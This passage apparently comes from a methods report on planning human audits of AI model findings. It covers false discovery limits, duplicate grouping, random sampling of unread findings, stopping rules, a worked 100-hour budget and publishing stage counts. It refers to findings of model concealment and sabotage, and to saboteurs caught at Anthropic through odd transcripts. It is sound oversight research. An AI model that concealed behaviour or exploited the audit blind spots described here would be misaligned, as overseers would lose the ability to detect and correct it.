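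Even with ideal reference data, limiting the share of false findings does not keep an audit from missing serious problems. An empty list would meet the limit. Suppose one list of 20 findings has 18 that are real but minor and two that are false, while another has ten false findings and ten real ones, including evidence of sabotage. Only the first list meets a 10% limit, but the second is far more useful to an audit, and fully checking its ten false findings would take only 20 hours.

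Jin and Candès point out that reversing the test limits the share of important cases among the discarded ones. This helps little with rare dangers, because a 1% limit on about 9,480 discarded findings allows about 95 important ones. False discovery limits work better for long lists of minor findings that auditors want to publish without checking each one.

### Duplicates and exploration

The priority rule treats each finding separately, but near-duplicates share much of their value. Suppose five features all seem to represent concealment, and checking each one takes 4 hours and is worth 0.5 per hour, like the grave finding above. If the first check confirms the problem, the developer will probably act on it, and c for the others might fall from 0.8 to 0.1. Even if p for the others rose from 0.05 to 0.3, the next check would be worth only 0.3 × 50 × 0.1 / 4, or about 0.38 per hour, so an unrelated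 grave finding worth 0.5 per hour should come first. If the first check shows instead that the feature's name is misleading, p should fall for every feature with that name.

Similar findings should be grouped before statistical selection. *Diversifying Conformal Selections* (2025) warns that conformal selection may pick many similar candidates, and that removing some afterwards can break the limit on the share of false findings. For example, a selection of 100 findings with ten false ones meets a 10% limit. If 80 of the 90 real findings are versions of one feature and the auditors merge them into one, 11 real findings and ten false ones remain, so 48% are false.

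Reviewers also have to spend some hours on findings that rank low, or they will never learn whether the ranking is right. The US Internal Revenue Service does this with tax returns. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes how the agency uses research audits both to estimate unpaid tax and to train the model that picks returns for ordinary audits. It doesn't use the ordinary audits for either purpose, because they cover only returns that the model had already flagged. In 2006, 13,403 research audits represented about 133 million returns. The average correction was $2,258 in the sample but $964 after the sample was weighted to match all returns, so ignoring the weights would have more than doubled the estimate.

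Importance sampling also lets auditors mix targeted and random tests. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) directs a share α of the tests at suspected failures and draws the rest at random, so no test counts for more than 1 / (1 − α) times its normal weight. Targeting can increase the number of tests needed to confirm a good explanation. In one experiment, targeting 30% of the tests raised that number from 64 to 131.

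Dividing the exploration hours in a more elaborate way may not help much. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) used early results to learn which tasks needed more human labels. Their method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in one test and up to 4.5% fewer in the other. On a sample of 1,400 findings at a minute each, those savings would be at most about five hours and one hour.

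### When to stop

A common rule is to stop after a long run of irrelevant items. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) objects that this gives no information about recall. If reviewers went through the 518 flagged findings in random order, they would have a 14% chance of seeing no important ones in the first 50, even though 19 of the 518 are important.

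Another rule is to estimate the number of important findings from a sample and stop reviewing once that many have been found. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) calls this seriously flawed because it ignores sampling error. A random 1,000 findings from the running example would contain two important ones on average. If the sample happened to contain one, the auditors would estimate a total of ten and stop with half of the important findings still undiscovered. If it contained four, they would estimate 40 and end up reviewing every finding.

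Even an accurate recall target counts every relevant item equally, as *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) points out. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, stop instead when another document is no longer worth its cost to the decision. Applied to a release, let b be the chance that the model has a serious problem, M the cost of wrongly releasing it and F the cost of wrongly holding it back. If ρ is the chance that the next check provides decisive evidence, auditors should continue only while

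ρ × min[b × M, (1 − b) × F] > cost of the next check

Suppose b is 5%, M is 1,000 and F is 100. The smaller term, bM, is 50, so a check with a 1% chance of being decisive (ρ) is worth at most 0.5. Because the budget is fixed, each check gives up what those hours could achieve elsewhere. If the next-best use is worth 0.09 per hour, a two-hour check gives up 0.18 and is worth doing. Once ρ falls to 0.3%, the check is worth at most 0.15, and the auditors should spend the hours on the next-best use instead.

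The formula also includes the harm from acting on a false finding, whereas the priority rule counts only the harm from ignoring a real one. If b is 50%, the developer should already be holding the model back, and a check is useful mainly because it might prevent an unnecessary delay. In tests on patent searches and medical reviews, Fletcher and Stevenson's rules generally gave better results than recall targets, though only under the costs and benefits they had assumed.

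Experiments within a full check need a stopping rule too. If a reviewer keeps testing a feature on new prompts and stops as soon as the result looks convincing, an ordinary confidence interval will overstate the certainty of the result. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often someone looks at them. Using these, confirming that a known circuit in GPT-2 recovered at least 90% of a behaviour took 102 runs, compared with 1,875 for a simpler kind of interval with the same protection.

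### A plan for 100 hours

In the running example, screening the 518 flagged findings and a random sample of 1,400 unread ones takes about 32 hours, which leaves 68 hours. Suppose reviewers keep 70% of the important findings they see, 5% of the unimportant flagged ones and 0.5% of the unimportant unread ones, which should look less suspicious. They would keep 38 flagged findings, 13 of them important. They would also keep about seven findings from the random sample, and all of these need full checks before anyone can conclude that the sample contains no important findings.

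| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Screen 518 flagged findings | 8.6 |
| Screen 1,400 random unread findings | 23.3 |
| Screen 100 planted findings, half of them harmless | 1.7 |
| Read the 60 most serious-sounding dismissals again | 1.0 |
| Full checks on seven findings from the random sample | 14.0 |
| Full checks on 20 flagged findings, by value per hour | 40.0 |
| Full checks on five flagged findings that reviewers choose | 10.0 |
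| Spare | 1.4 |

The second reading would add about three findings to the 38, so the auditors could fully check 25 of 41. They would confirm about eight of the 20 important findings if their ranking is no better than chance, and about 14 if it is perfect.

The next table shows what other plans would achieve, assuming that full checks are always right, ranking is no better than chance, and a second reader catches half of the important findings the first one dismissed. The last column is the 95% upper limit on important findings in the unread pile if the random sample contains none, allowing for those that screening misses.

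| Plan | Important findings confirmed | Limit on the unread pile |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 | 29 |
| Random sample of 2,030 | 6 | 20 |
| Random sample of 400 | 13 | 102 |
| No random sample | 14 | None |
| Second reading of all 480 dismissals | 5 | 29 |
| No screening, full checks on 50 random flagged findings | 2 | None |

Reviewers confirm about six fewer findings if they use the sample of 1,400, because screening it takes 23 hours and fully checking its false alarms takes another 14. It is still a reasonable choice for a new filter. If the filter had missed ten important findings instead of one, reviewers would have a 66% chance of catching at least one in a sample of 1,400, but only a 26% chance in a sample of 400. For a filter that had done well in several similar audits, the smaller sample would be better.

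Rereading every dismissal is a poor use of time here because it would recover about three important findings but also add 24 unimportant ones to a queue that is already too long for the remaining hours. Rereading makes more sense in an audit with time to spare for full checks, or for the few dismissals with the highest h.

### What to fix in advance and what to publish

Before review starts, the auditors should write down what counts as important, how they will set h, the filter's threshold, the size of the random sample and the criteria for deciding in a full check whether a finding is real. A few severity levels are enough for h if reviewers handle findings at each level differently.

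Choices made after seeing the results can change the conclusion. Asiaee compared a small image-recognition network with a compressed version by swapping parts of their internal activity between images. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each part had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A reviewer who chose the chance of swapping after seeing these results could report either number. Someone who tests many features and reports the best should also correct for the number tested.

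Plans will need to change, for instance if one probe turns out to be broken. A named audit lead who doesn't answer to the team releasing the model should decide on each change and log the time and reason. The random sample is the most tempting thing to cut, because reviewing it turns up no problems when all is well, so cutting it should require a second person's approval.

The audit report should publish the counts at each stage, which Anthropic's account of its Mythos Preview pipeline mostly left out. In the running example they might be:

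| Count | Result |
|---|---|
| Findings after grouping duplicates | 10,000 |
| Findings flagged and screened | 518 |
| Flagged findings kept after both readings | 41 |
| Kept findings fully checked, and confirmed | 25, 8 |
| Kept findings that nobody fully checked | 16 |
| Unread findings sampled, kept and confirmed | 1,400, 7, 0 |
| Important planted findings shown, and kept | 50, 35 |

From these, an outsider can work out that 32% of the fully checked findings were important, so the other 16 may include about five more, which would bring the total to 13. Since reviewers kept 70% of the planted findings, the 518 flagged ones probably included about 13 / 0.7, or 19, important ones. This estimate would be too high if the auditors had checked the most promising findings first, and too low if planted findings were easier to spot than real ones. The report should therefore also cover how the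 auditors chose what to check, how many hours each task took and what they changed along the way.

### Room for judgement

The plan lets reviewers choose five full checks because the rule uses only the information in its estimates. A reviewer may notice that two minor findings come from the same transcript, or that a harmless-looking feature activates just before the model deletes a file. Bowman identified the saboteurs at Anthropic partly by following up odd transcripts that a fixed formula would not have selected. Shah and colleagues warn that a ranking built on the wrong costs will systematically leave some cases unreviewed, and a reviewer who sees those cases may be the first to notice.

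*ACS* (2025) describes a form of conformal selection that lets analysts change the ranking at their discretion as information comes in, for example to favour underrepresented kinds of candidate, while keeping the statistical limit on false discoveries.

Auditors can also test whether reviewers choose findings better than the rule does. Reviewers should record why they chose each finding before checking it, and the audit should report the results for those findings separately. Suppose three of the five findings that reviewers chose turn out to be important, compared with five of the 20 that the rule chose. That would be a reason to let reviewers choose more findings next time, but not a strong one, because they would get three or more out of five about 10% of the time even if their choices were no better than the rule's.
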